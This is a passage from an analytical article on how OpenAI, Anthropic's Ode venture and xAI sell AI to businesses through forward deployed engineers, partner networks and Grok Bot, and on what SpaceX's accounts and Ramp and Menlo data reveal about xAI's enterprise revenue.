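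The venture has about $1.5 billion in commitments. Anthropic and the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman are each putting in around $300 million, and Goldman Sachs $150 million, according to *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. That leaves about $450 million for the other investors. Anthropic is supplying about a fifth of the money for a standalone company, while OpenAI kept a majority of DeployCo.

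Some of the investors also do business with Anthropic's competitors. Goldman Sachs backs DeployCo as well and was a lead bank on SpaceX's listing. Apollo tested Grok in the same month that Anthropic named it as an investor. Musk's ties to Wall Street could get xAI a trial at such firms, but these firms still invested in its rivals.

In July the venture took the name Ode with Anthropic, usually shortened to Ode. Its core is Fractional AI, a small engineering firm it bought in May, whose founders now run Ode, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026). Ode had about 160 senior engineers by August, according to the Wall Street Journal, cited in *AI: Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026). That month it also bought Casper Studios, which specialises in connecting Claude to software a client's staff already use, according to *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode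 Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026).

By November Ode was working with several dozen companies, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French summary of The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. Ode's investors owned about half of them, including at least six owned by Blackstone. The other half are better evidence of demand, because they had no shared owner to introduce them to Ode.

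### Thirty days saved at LogicGate

LogicGate sells software that companies use to track risks and legal rules. Before a new customer can use it, LogicGate's staff have to set it up around the customer's rules and procedures, which took 120 days. Ode and LogicGate's *Ode with Anthropic and LogicGate Announce Partnership to Scale Expert-Led Client Outcomes* explains that the project aimed to speed up this work and let the setup team do more for each customer.

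For a fixed fee of a few million dollars, Ode built an AI agent that cut the time to 90 days or less. LogicGate owns the agent outright and is selling it to other companies, with a public launch planned for the end of November. Le Fil IA doesn't report how many engineers Ode sent, how long they stayed or who measured the improvement. Ode normally sends small teams of senior engineers, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*.

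Whether saving 30 days is worth a few million dollars depends on how many customers LogicGate signs. Suppose it signs 200 a year at $100,000 each and can't bill them until setup is finished. Billing each one 30 days sooner would bring in about $8,200 more per customer, or $1.6 million a year. A $3 million project would pay for itself in a little under two years, before counting any staff time saved or sales of the agent. With 20 new customers a year, it would take 18 years.

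A client could avoid this gamble by paying according to results. Ode would like more of its clients to do so, but fewer than 10% do. The two sides have to agree on what to measure and where the client started, so Ode negotiates these terms after signing the contract, once its engineers have collected the data. The bonus usually depends on the operating profit of one division. That number is easy to find in the accounts, but it can also rise because a competitor has closed, and Ode would then collect a bonus for profit its work didn't produce.

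Hyde, a smaller competitor, sends two engineers for about four weeks and ties almost half of its contract revenue to results such as a car dealer's sales targets.

### xAI next to its rivals

The Information counted more than a dozen people in xAI's corporate sales group, including salespeople as well as engineers, so that count is only roughly comparable to the staff numbers below.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
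|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than a dozen in corporate sales, spring 2026 | About 140 in-house and 200 at DeployCo, August 2026 | About 160 engineers at Ode, August 2026, besides its own |
| Size of work | Tests worth from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million | Problems worth at least tens of millions to the client | A few million dollars at LogicGate |
| Clients | Musk's companies, government, firms with ties to Musk | Large companies, with long-standing customers first at DeployCo | Mid-sized companies through Ode, the largest through consultancies |
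| Intermediaries | A partner network from October 2026 | Private equity firms and consultancies | Private equity firms and consultancies |

These amounts are the nearest thing to a minimum contract, but they measure different things. OpenAI's engineers look for a problem that costs the client tens of millions of dollars or more, which is a poor guide to what OpenAI charges to solve it. A high threshold still matters to xAI because it leaves smaller companies to OpenAI's competitors. Shift4's contract, at several million dollars, might have been too small to interest OpenAI much. However, Ode targets companies of about that size, so xAI may have to compete for them.

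OpenAI and Anthropic can also reach companies that their own engineers never visit. OpenAI is spending $150 million on a network of consultancies that will help sell and install its products, 赵 reports. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reports that IBM's consulting business agreed in August to use forward deployed engineers trained by OpenAI. The arrangement could become awkward because the consultancies sell much the same service as DeployCo. McKinsey and Capgemini have invested in DeployCo but may also compete with it for clients. When The Decoder asked Fournier what separated DeployCo's work from theirs, he gave no clear answer.

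Anthropic's rule is simpler because it separates clients by size, but growing firms tend to want bigger clients. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, treated the venture as a challenge to consultancies from the day Anthropic announced it.

### Who controls what the engineers build

Critics say the method makes clients dependent on the supplier. Activant Capital, an investment firm, argues that an ordinary engineering firm has to make a profit on its engineers, while OpenAI and Anthropic can use theirs to sell more model usage. They can therefore undercut independent firms, and they earn more if the finished system uses more computing than it needs.

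It can be hard to tell whether a supplier is acting in the client's interest. BBVA's checking agents, for example, made the tool more accurate but also gave OpenAI more text to charge for. An independent engineer might have recommended the same design, perhaps with a cheaper model from another company to do the checking.

OpenAI responds that its engineers should make themselves unnecessary. Jarvis told Ojstersek that if a client has to call the engineers back about the same problem, they probably didn't solve it. They hand the finished system to the client's own staff or to a partner. Fournier says part of his team's job is to explain to clients that they don't need the most expensive model for every task. Yet OpenAI also promises that DeployCo's engineers will build systems designed to improve as OpenAI releases new models. This is useful to clients who want to stay with OpenAI, but it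 complicates leaving.

Ode has gone further to reassure clients. Most of them own the software it builds and can keep using it, or even sell it, without paying royalties. Ode also calls itself "Claude-first", which means it will use a competitor's model where Claude isn't suitable. By contrast, Anthropic's in-house engineers try to keep ownership of the software they write and license it to the client, and some companies have refused, according to Le Fil IA. Those refusals suggest that buyers take the danger seriously.

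A client that owns the code still depends on the model the code calls. To switch models, the client has to check the system's answers again, which requires a good set of tests and people who understand the system.

### Intercom moves from OpenAI to Claude

In 2023 Intercom, which makes customer-service software, built Fin, an automated agent that answers customers' questions, on OpenAI's GPT-4. In October 2024 it released a new version that ran on Anthropic's Claude. Intercom switched because Claude did better when its engineers compared the models on the kind of questions Fin has to answer.

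The move shows that even a company whose main product depends on a model can switch suppliers. But Intercom is a software company with its own AI specialists. The community banks and regional health systems that Anthropic wants to reach through Ode need it because they lack such specialists. Clients like these, which most need a supplier's engineers, will therefore find it hardest to switch.

Being first gave OpenAI little protection at Intercom, where it had more than a year's head start but lost the work to a better model. xAI could win over companies that use ChatGPT in the same way, but it could also lose companies that have chosen Grok.

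### Work that fits only one client

The other common objection is that custom work can't be reused for other clients. A tool built around BBVA's credit files won't work at a hospital, and may need heavy changes even at another bank. If engineers have to start again for each client, the supplier can grow only as fast as it hires, like a consultancy.

OpenAI says it uses these projects to find problems that many clients share. Its job advertisement *Platform Engineering Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes turning what the company's engineers learn into "repeatable patterns, and durable products". OpenAI's best example began in 2023 at Klarna, a Swedish payments company that wanted AI to handle customer service. Klarna had more than 400 policies, too many for engineers to write separate instructions for each, so they made a template with blanks for the policy and the tools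 it needed. They also attached a set of tests to each type of request.

With this method, Klarna went from 20 policies to more than 400. OpenAI published a version of it called Swarm, and its engineers then used the same approach at T-Mobile, on a job OpenAI considered ten times as complex. OpenAI later turned it into the Agent SDK, a toolkit that any developer can use. Developing the method into a product for thousands took about two years and work with at least two large clients.

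Jarvis usually hopes for more modest reuse, about 20% of a first project and about 50% after two or three more of the same kind. If the first takes 1,000 days of engineers' time, the second would take about 800 and a later one about 500. Jarvis also says that OpenAI is still "very much at the start" with most of its product ideas, and that its worst mistakes came from trying to build for everyone before it understood one client's problem.

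It is hard to answer both this objection and the one about dependence. To reuse code, a supplier has to keep the rights to it, as Anthropic's in-house engineers try to do. Ode gives those rights to its clients, which makes them less dependent but leaves Ode with less to sell to the next client. LogicGate, for example, sells the agent to other companies itself. Ode keeps mainly what its engineers learned, and each engineer can work in only one place at a time.

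Engineers are also scarce. In October Anthropic announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 deployment engineers at its clients and partners by the end of 2027, Le Fil IA reports. That is $10,000 per person, far less than the cost of employing an engineer for a year. A client with its own trained staff would need fewer visits from outside engineers and could run its own tests, although its staff would have learned the job using Claude.

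## From office visits to a partner network

OpenAI and Anthropic are short of engineers even though they and their ventures employ hundreds, and xAI started with far fewer. By October 2026, xAI had begun training other companies' engineers to install Grok and was selling a product that employees can set up without an engineer. xAI would want both because its own engineers can visit only a limited number of clients.

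### What a visit costs

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose xAI sends three engineers to a client for four months. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, the visit costs $500,000. The client then signs a contract for $3 million a year. If running the model uses up half of that (a gross margin of 50%), xAI keeps $125,000 a month and recovers the cost of the visit in four months. If the client signs only a $300,000-a-year pilot, xAI keeps $12,500 a month and needs 40 months. Few pilots last that long, so a small one loses money unless the client expands it. The Information reported that xAI's big clients were running tests ranging from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, so they probably included deals of both sizes.

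The salary is roughly in line with what xAI offers. Exponent's *xAI Forward Deployed Engineer jobs* (2026) lists base pay of $180,000 to $440,000, with a midpoint of $310,000. Shares, payroll taxes, insurance, flights and hotels are extra. SpaceXAI asked for at least five years of technical work with customers, so it was unlikely to pay the bottom of the range.

Pay matters less than how often the visits lead to a contract. If only one visit in four does, that contract has to cover the cost of all four.

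| Assumptions | Cost per contract won | Payback on $3 million a year | Payback on $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, every visit succeeds | $500,000 | 4 months | 40 months |
| Each engineer costs $300,000 a year | $300,000 | 2.4 months | 24 months |
| One visit in four succeeds | $2 million | 16 months | 160 months |

In the last row, a client that signed for $3 million and left after a year would have cost xAI $500,000 more than it brought in. xAI has not published its success rate, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

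Visits require engineers even when they are profitable. A team of three can make three four-month visits a year. To win $1 billion of new yearly revenue in contracts worth $3 million each, xAI would need about 330 engineers, even if every visit led to a contract.

xAI does not seem to have been hiring on that scale. On 9 July, less than four months after Bloomberg's article, Exponent found a single opening for a forward deployed engineer, to work with customers of X's API, and no formal department for such engineers. xAI has used other titles for similar jobs, as it did with government clients, and a list of openings leaves out the people it already employs. But a company that meant to fill its clients' offices with its own staff would probably have been advertising more than one job.

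Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?* doubts that SpaceX knows how to sell to big companies. The research firm argues that such sales take account managers, engineers and outside resellers, whereas SpaceX has sold rockets to a handful of government buyers. It thinks SpaceX would do best to use another company's sales force. This slightly understates SpaceX's experience, since Starlink has sales and engineering teams for aviation and shipping, though those teams sell internet connections.

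### Other companies' engineers

xAI opened its partner network on 22 October. SpaceXSI divides the members into two groups. Transformation Partners are consultancies and IT contractors that install Grok at their clients' businesses. Marketplace Partners write plug-ins that connect Grok to software the clients already use. A ready-made connection to a company's sales records, for example, can spare an engineer weeks of work.

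xAI also trains Transformation Partners' staff and accredits them as forward deployed engineers. At the launch, it said that more than 130 companies had taken part in an early version of the network and that it had trained engineers at more than 30 organisations. It didn't say how many engineers. If each organisation sent two, xAI has about 60 accredited people to call on, and if each sent 50, it has 1,500.

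Neither of xAI's figures is a count of customers. xAI says partners are already working with customers of every size, from startups to some of the 20 largest American companies, but it does not give the number of contracts or the revenue. Kovar (2026) reports in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program* that SpaceX did not answer a request to discuss the details. Each group of partners has three tiers, according to Kovar, and a Transformation Partner's tier depends on its experience and how well its customers do. OpenAI also ranks its partners in three tiers, based partly on sales.

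Members of xAI's partner network include Nvidia, Apollo, Bain, Booz Allen Hamilton and the data companies Snowflake and Databricks, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX联手英伟达、阿波罗等130家公司推出合作伙伴计划，部署并改进Grok AI系统* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Apollo had tested Grok in the spring and invested in Anthropic's venture, so joining the network is not a promise to use only Grok.

Some of the 130 partners came with SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, so the total is a weaker measure of how many firms Grok attracted by itself. Scott Blahauvietz, who runs AI sales at Ahead, an IT firm in Chicago, told Kovar that Ahead was in the network because it had been a Cursor partner before the purchase. He doubted that xAI had "a very mature partner program" of its own before then, and credited much of the new one to Cursor. Ashley Hickey, the executive who appears to run the new program, used to manage Cursor's North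 American partners.

Cursor's influence may also explain why so many of the partners talk about programming. Rediff's *Tech Mahindra And SpaceXSI Join Forces For AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes an Indian IT firm's plan to use xAI's coding tools to modernise old software for clients including banks and telecoms companies. Bain's launch statement was about software development. xAI chose Fabric Group, an Australian firm that joined before October, for its software development work, xAI's regional president said in techpartner.news' *SpaceXAI names Fabric Group as one of first APJ partners*.

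### What Coforge does for its clients

Coforge, an Indian IT services firm with more than 45,000 staff, joined as a Transformation Partner on 6 November. It will build Grok tools for particular industries and fit them into clients' existing systems, according to Business Standard's *Coforge joins SpaceX partner network to deploy Grok solutions for clients* (2026). Coforge disclosed no financial terms.

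The work will go to Momentuum Blue, Coforge's unit of forward deployed engineers, which launched in July as Momentuum AI (Coforge, 2026). Coforge's *Momentuum blue* describes each team as one senior engineer, some junior ones and AI agents that take over routine work. The team first studies the client's problem, measures current performance and agrees with the client on what counts as success. It then builds a working system with the client's staff and, if that goes well, extends it to other departments. xAI's engineers followed much the same order at Shift4, but they were still trying to win a contract.

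Coforge also ties its fee to the result. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim and Coforge promises to cut that to six. If the team only gets it down to eight, the insurer won't owe the full fee. Coforge says it sets the target before work begins, while Ode, Anthropic's venture, works out such terms after signing. Coforge doesn't say how much of its fee depends on the result. If it's only 5%, a client would still pay 95% for a failed project, so the arrangement would offer little protection.

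xAI would normally get paid for the insurer's use of Grok either way, so Coforge carries most of the risk. That is a good arrangement for xAI as long as Coforge chooses Grok, and Coforge has made no promise to do so. Coforge trains its engineers on Claude Code and Cursor. It names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as partners, and says it picks whatever technology suits the problem.

In September, Coforge (2026) was advertising a service that lets companies use the best available models without depending on one supplier. It had already helped a large American bank cut its AI costs by managing which model handled each request. Such a system might send work to Grok at first, because Grok is cheap and much of a bank's work is routine, but it could move that work elsewhere as soon as another supplier charged less.

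Galatiq is a less neutral partner. It places engineers at companies to install Grok and describes itself as "purpose-built" for SpaceX's AI. Its engineers are the most like xAI's own of any in the network, since the firm has little to sell if a client prefers Claude. By contrast, zeb (2026), another launch partner, calls itself "frontier-agnostic", meaning it will install any leading company's model.

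### What xAI gains and what it gives up

When a partner pays the engineers, xAI can make money on much smaller contracts. The $300,000 pilot in the example above took 40 months to cover the cost of the visit. If Coforge does the work, xAI still pays for some training and support but keeps most of its $12,500 a month from the start.

The client now pays for the engineers. If the work costs Coforge $500,000, Coforge will want to charge more than that, so the client would pay more for the installation than for a year of Grok. A large bank may not mind, but a small company may buy only a few chatbot seats instead.

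A partner can also make up for xAI's inexperience with big businesses. A contractor that has worked for a bank for years has already passed the bank's checks. The bank would still have to examine Grok, but a contractor it trusts could help answer its questions.

The network doesn't end the shortage of engineers, however. Coforge advertises its academy with the words "Twenty seats. Four hundred conversations." The course takes 12 weeks, so if twenty is the size of a class, four classes a year would produce 80 engineers. Those engineers will also install models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

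xAI gives up some of what it learns from visits, too. If one of its own engineers sees Grok misread a merchant's complaint, she can show the researchers the next day. A Coforge engineer with a deadline may just move that task to Claude, and xAI might notice only that the client was using fewer tokens. OpenAI has kept an in-house team for this reason. xAI could ask partners to report such problems, but a partner that sells several models has less reason to spend time improving one of them.

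The client, however, may get better advice, because an engineer from Coforge can say that Grok is the wrong choice. Coforge isn't entirely disinterested, since it gets subsidised training material from some AI companies and earns money from complicated projects, but its income doesn't depend on Grok.

Smaller firms are interested in xAI for reasons that have little to do with Grok's quality. Kelly Yeh, who runs Phalanx Technology Group, an IT firm in Virginia, told Kovar that some customers won't want to deal with Anthropic, Microsoft or Google and will need an alternative. Yeh had not yet approached xAI and expected to keep recommending Microsoft's Copilot to many clients. Yeh also wanted to know how xAI would stop private data from leaking, the first question every client asks. xAI has answers for its business products, but a partner has to know them well enough to repeat them to a nervous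 client.

### Teaching a bot instead of hiring an engineer

xAI's other way around the shortage is to let employees automate their own work. Grok Bot, which it launched in August, is an agent that carries out tasks on a computer of its own in the cloud, using apps and websites much as a person would. A version for companies followed on 3 September, as SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) announced.

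An employee creates a separate Bot for each job and messages it as she would a colleague. She teaches it a task by doing it once while the Bot follows along. The Bot saves the steps, and she can correct it. From then on it does the job by itself and contacts her when it has finished or needs a decision. She can give a colleague a Bot that works well as a template. Bots can also message each other, so she doesn't have to copy information between them.

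A buyer might check every Monday which software subscriptions are about to renew. She opens a spreadsheet, finds the contracts that end within 60 days, looks up how many people used each product and drafts a note to the department that pays for it. The Bot could learn that in one sitting. But if none of that day's contracts was in euros or required 90 days' notice, the Bot would not have seen how she handles such contracts. She would have to spot and correct its mistake, perhaps after the company had missed a deadline.

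A visiting engineer would have asked about such exceptions at the start and tested the program on last year's contracts. With Grok Bot, the employee has to do the engineer's checking as well as her own job. That is reasonable for a weekly note to colleagues, but it would be a poor arrangement for Shift4's churn model, which needs records from several departments and a comparison group to show whether it works.

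Most of the uses SpaceXAI describes are the simpler kind, and many produce only a draft. Bots write emails to sales prospects for someone to review in the morning, build shortlists of job candidates, and look for bugs in code. One purchasing Bot has found "tens of thousands of dollars" in possible savings, though xAI doesn't say at how many companies. The recruiting Bot goes further and submits interview scorecards based on the day's recorded calls. A mistake there could keep a candidate from getting the job, and xAI doesn't mention any human review of that step.

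### Controls and customers

A company with thousands of Bots needs to know what they can access. SpaceXAI says each user's Bots run separately from everyone else's and can't access anything until the user signs them in to an account. The business version adds access, network and audit controls, but xAI doesn't explain them further in its announcement. In products like this, access controls usually let a manager decide who may create a Bot and which accounts it may use. Network controls usually limit the sites it can visit, and an audit log usually records what it did and when.

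Starting with no access is sensible, but it protects less once the Bot starts work. The buyer's Bot needs her email account to send the notes, and unless the company restricts it, it may be able to read everything else in her inbox. An audit log would help the company find out afterwards what the Bot had opened. Some early users deleted AI agents over privacy worries, according to a Business Insider article cited in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026). One of them still used Grok Bot but had not connected it to his email.

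xAI named three customers: Legora, which makes AI for lawyers, the server maker Supermicro, and ServiceTitan, which sells software to plumbers and other trades. None of them is one of Musk's companies, although Supermicro has supplied servers for xAI's data centre in Memphis. xAI says their teams use Grok Bot every day, mostly for work other than engineering. It doesn't say how many employees that involves, what the companies pay, or whether any of its engineers had to visit them.

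The announcement also says that thousands of organisations had adopted Grok Bot within weeks and that users had created millions of Bots. One person can create a Bot in a few minutes, so those numbers are evidence of curiosity more than commitment. The two free weeks for companies with business contracts for Grok or Cursor made it even easier to try, because they covered all staff, including people without a seat. A company with 200 seats and 5,000 employees could let all 5,000 try it, and xAI would pay for the computing time but would not have to pay to send three engineers.

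Grok Bot had more than 800,000 paying users a week by October, twice as many as a month earlier, according to SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, quoted by 凤凰网. That is better evidence than the count of Bots, because these people were paying. Shotwell said business use was growing, but the figure doesn't separate employees from individuals who bought it for themselves.

### Claude inside Grok Bot

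On 7 October, Musk announced that SpaceX would use whichever model suited each job best, even a competitor's. Constantin reports that Grok Bot, which had run only on SpaceX's own models, would now also use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney for images and Suno for music. Musk did not say which tasks would go to Claude, but difficult programming seems likely, since Claude was still ahead of Grok there.

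This is mostly good for customers. In March, Shift4 had to divide its work between two suppliers, using Claude for coding and Grok for much of the rest. Grok Bot would now do some of that itself. But a client whose lawyers had approved xAI would also have to find out what Anthropic could see and how long it kept the data. The client might want a setting that restricted certain work to Grok, especially if it had chosen xAI to avoid dealing with Anthropic.

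If the customer pays the same either way, xAI earns less when Claude does a job than when Grok does, because it has to pay Anthropic for Claude, perhaps at a discount, but pays only its own computing costs for Grok. At list prices, a job with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $2.30 on Grok 4.7 and $5 on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could also raise its price or refuse to supply a competitor.

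xAI may still come out ahead if the alternative is losing the customer. Much of what makes Grok Bot hard to leave is the routines that employees have taught it and the accounts they have connected, and those stay with xAI whichever model does the work. Cursor, too, began by selling access to other companies' models.

It does let an xAI engineer offer Claude as part of the product when she pitches to a company that uses it, so she no longer has to argue that Grok is better at everything. If the company signs, xAI gets the contract and Anthropic gets paid for some of the work. But if Claude turns out to do most of the work that the staff value, the company may buy it directly from Anthropic.

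## What SpaceX's accounts and market data show

If xAI's visits to clients were winning much business, its revenue should reflect it. Bloomberg's revenue figures for xAI were about $500 million for 2025 and $2 billion for 2026, according to Techzine. SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, published in May 2026, put the 2025 revenue of its AI business at $3.2 billion.

### Two figures for 2025

The larger figure covers more than xAI because SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combines X and xAI into a single AI segment. The accounts for earlier years treat SpaceX as if it had owned both all along. The segment's revenue in 2025 was $3,201 million, of which $1,844 million, or 58%, came from advertising on X.

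SpaceX calls the other $1,357 million "AI solutions and infrastructure". Besides software for businesses, this category includes X's Premium subscriptions, which give users of the social network extra features, and licences to use X's data. Bloomberg's figure of $500 million for xAI is consistent with that total and would leave about $857 million for X's subscriptions and data.

Individuals probably paid most of the $500 million. Social Media Today, citing the prospectus, reports about 6.3 million paying subscribers, 4.4 million on X Premium plans and 1.9 million on SuperGrok plans. At an assumed average of $20 a month, the SuperGrok subscribers would pay $456 million a year. xAI probably had fewer subscribers during 2025, so companies may have paid more of the total than this estimate suggests, but corporate contracts can't have been a large business.

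SpaceX's "solutions and infrastructure" category grew by $465 million in 2025. SpaceX attributes $365 million of the rise to X and Grok subscriptions and $88 million to data licences, which leaves $12 million for everything else. In the first quarter of 2026, the category was $191 million larger than a year before. Subscriptions account for $177 million of that increase and data licences for $12 million, which leaves $2 million.

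Those remainders may not include all of xAI's sales to companies, because SpaceX may count Grok Business seats as subscriptions. API sales are more likely to be in the remainders. If they are, they had hardly grown by the end of March, unless something else in the category shrank. A contract of $5 million a year, the size assumed earlier for Shift4, would bring in $1.25 million a quarter, more than half of the $2 million.

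X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the same quarter. SpaceX blames a rebuild of the advertising system, which briefly disrupted sales. The segment's total revenue was $818 million, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

### The lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting computers to Anthropic, one of the two companies whose clients xAI was trying to win. Under a compute lease like this one, the customer runs its own models on machines in someone else's data centre.

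SpaceX set out the terms of Anthropic's lease in the first version of its prospectus. Anthropic gets capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, the data centres that xAI built to train Grok, and pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. It paid less in May and June 2026, while the capacity was coming into use. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data. The lease would bring in nearly $45 billion over its full term, according to a Bloomberg calculation cited in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

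That total is far from certain, because either company can end the lease with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can count on roughly the next three months' rent, or $3.75 billion. Even so, one month's rent equals the revenue from 250 one-year contracts worth $5 million each.

The lease gives SpaceX mixed interests. Its fee doesn't depend on how many clients Anthropic has, but Anthropic will keep paying only while it has enough work to fill the machines. If xAI's engineers persuaded many companies to give up Claude, they would take business from their owner's largest AI customer. The conflict hardly matters at the scale of Shift4, since a few million dollars is tiny beside $15 billion a year. It would matter more if xAI won contracts on the scale of OpenAI's work with BBVA.

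SpaceX told investors that its arrangement with Anthropic lets it earn money from unused computers and still reclaim them for its own projects. If demand for Grok grew enough, SpaceX could give notice and use the machines to serve xAI's clients, and Anthropic would have to look for capacity elsewhere. SpaceX would need to expect more than $1.25 billion a month from Grok to make that worthwhile on revenue alone.

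Google, which also sells AI models to businesses, signed a compute deal in June, according to The Verge's *SpaceX made more revenue as an AI company than a space company*.

### Where the 2026 revenue came from

The leases greatly changed SpaceX's accounts within two quarters. SpaceX also completed its purchase of Cursor over the summer and renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence" in the autumn.

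| Quarter of 2026 | Segment revenue | Same quarter of 2025 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $818 million | $727 million | More subscriptions, less advertising |
| Second | $2.56 billion | About $740 million | Anthropic's lease, at a reduced fee |
| Third | $7.56 billion | $813 million | Anthropic's full fee, other leases, Cursor, more use of Grok |

In the second quarter, the segment's revenue was 247% higher than a year earlier, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). A single buyer, which SpaceX called "Customer B", supplied 19.5% of the whole company's $7.81 billion revenue, or about $1.52 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes this buyer to be Anthropic. The amount fits a reduced fee, since two months at the full price would have cost $2.5 billion. The rest of the segment's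 revenue was about $1.04 billion, some $220 million more than the whole segment's revenue in the first quarter.

Third-quarter revenue is harder to break down. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $538 million, and solutions and infrastructure brought in $7.022 billion. SpaceX attributes the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, Cursor and wider adoption of Grok, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

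A rough division is still possible. Anthropic's three-month fee should have been $3.75 billion, and Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* estimates that Cursor was making about $4 billion a year by May, or $1 billion a quarter.

| Part of third-quarter revenue | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising on X | $538 million | SpaceX's filing |
| Lease to Anthropic | $3.75 billion | Three months at the contract price |
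| Cursor | About $1 billion | Sacra's estimate |
| Google and other leases, X and Grok subscriptions, data licences, Grok's API | About $2.27 billion | What is left |

The Cursor figure could be too low, because Cursor was growing fast. It could also be too high, because SpaceX apparently closed the purchase after the quarter had begun and may have counted less than three months of Cursor's sales.

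Google's lease payments probably make up most of the last row. If advertising revenue was about the same in the second quarter as in the third, subscriptions, data and the API together made roughly $500 million in the second. They would have had to grow more than fourfold in three months to account for the whole row. Sacra estimates that the leases to Anthropic and Google bring in about $26 billion a year combined, which implies about $11 billion from Google, or $2.75 billion a quarter. That is more than the whole row, so Google can't have paid the full amount for the entire quarter unless Cursor or Anthropic brought in less than assumed here.

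These figures are so imprecise that Grok's share could be anything from a few hundred million dollars to well over $1 billion. They are also too imprecise to test the $2 billion that xAI expected for 2026. The segment made $10.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, but more than $5 billion of that was apparently rent from Anthropic.

### The figure SpaceX leaves out

SpaceX does not disclose how much companies pay to use Grok. The Innovation Attorney points out that its prospectus gave neither Grok's subscription revenue nor xAI's API revenue. EconoTimes reports that the third-quarter filing doesn't list the industries of SpaceX's compute customers or give the revenue from outside the technology sector.

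SpaceX does separate what households pay for Starlink from what businesses and governments pay. OpenAI says that more than half of its $10 billion in third-quarter revenue came from enterprises, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Investors can therefore put OpenAI's enterprise sales at over $5 billion for the quarter, but they can't tell whether xAI's were nearer $50 million or $500 million.

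The omission may be innocent, since Grok's corporate sales may be too small compared with the leases for SpaceX to report separately. But a company with a large and growing corporate business would usually want its shareholders to know about it.

Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argues that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside technology to pay for AI, EconoTimes reports. SpaceX's leases depend indirectly on such businesses, because Anthropic can afford its lease payments of $1.25 billion a month only if enough companies pay for Claude. SpaceX now seems to earn far more from Anthropic's success with clients than from xAI's.

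### How many companies pay xAI

Data from outside the company give a closer view of xAI's sales. Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and bill-payment software, counts how many of its customers pay each AI supplier. In October 2026, 6.3% of them paid xAI, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 44.8% paid Anthropic, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), published on 11 November. Kharazian, who compiles these figures for Ramp, mentions no stake in any of the three suppliers.

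xAI's share had risen by 2.2 percentage points in one month, the fastest growth of the three. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment for an AI product during the month, Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains. On a sample of 85,000, about 5,400 businesses were paying xAI in October, roughly 1,900 more than in September.

xAI's own engineers can't have visited 1,900 new customers in a month, and its partner network opened only on 22 October. Most of these companies probably signed up by themselves. Kharazian credits Grok's progress in coding and the popularity of Grok Bot. Many companies' free trials of Grok Bot would have ended in time for a first payment in late September or October. If Ramp counts payments to Cursor under xAI's name, the purchase could also have contributed.

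The three shares add up to 91.7%, but only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI, so those that did were paying an average of 1.6 of these three suppliers. In the month when xAI gained 2.2 points, Anthropic gained 1.1 and OpenAI's share didn't change. Most of xAI's new customers seem to have added Grok to the AI they already used, or to have been new to AI. Few can have dropped ChatGPT, as Shift4 planned to, unless OpenAI was gaining new customers as fast as it lost them.

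Kharazian expects the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic to become a three-way race, and calls xAI the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. But Ramp (2026) ranks xAI fourth for the whole year, with 115% growth in paying customers, and Anthropic first, with 142%. Fast growth is also easier from a small base, so Anthropic's lead in the number of paying customers was probably still widening.

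### How much they spend

A $30 seat and a $5 million contract can each count as one customer, and AI spending is very uneven. Kharazian reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get 80% of their revenue from 1% of businesses. Firms in the top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32, about half the price of one Grok Business seat. xAI could earn less from thousands of median firms than from one firm in the top 1%.

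Most of the heavy spending is on programming, which helps explain why SpaceX paid so much for Cursor. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. But customer service's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and xAI's engineers did this kind of work for Starlink and Shift4. Kharazian thinks cheaper, faster models suit these jobs better than the most powerful ones. Grok's low price should help it win such work, though other suppliers have cheap models too.

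*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published on 3 November by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, estimates suppliers' shares of spending rather than of customers. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on AI models through APIs, up from 40% a year before. OpenAI has 31% and Google 9%, which leaves 5% for xAI and everyone else. If the 4% that Menlo gives for open-source models is part of the same total, xAI shares about 1% with all the remaining suppliers.

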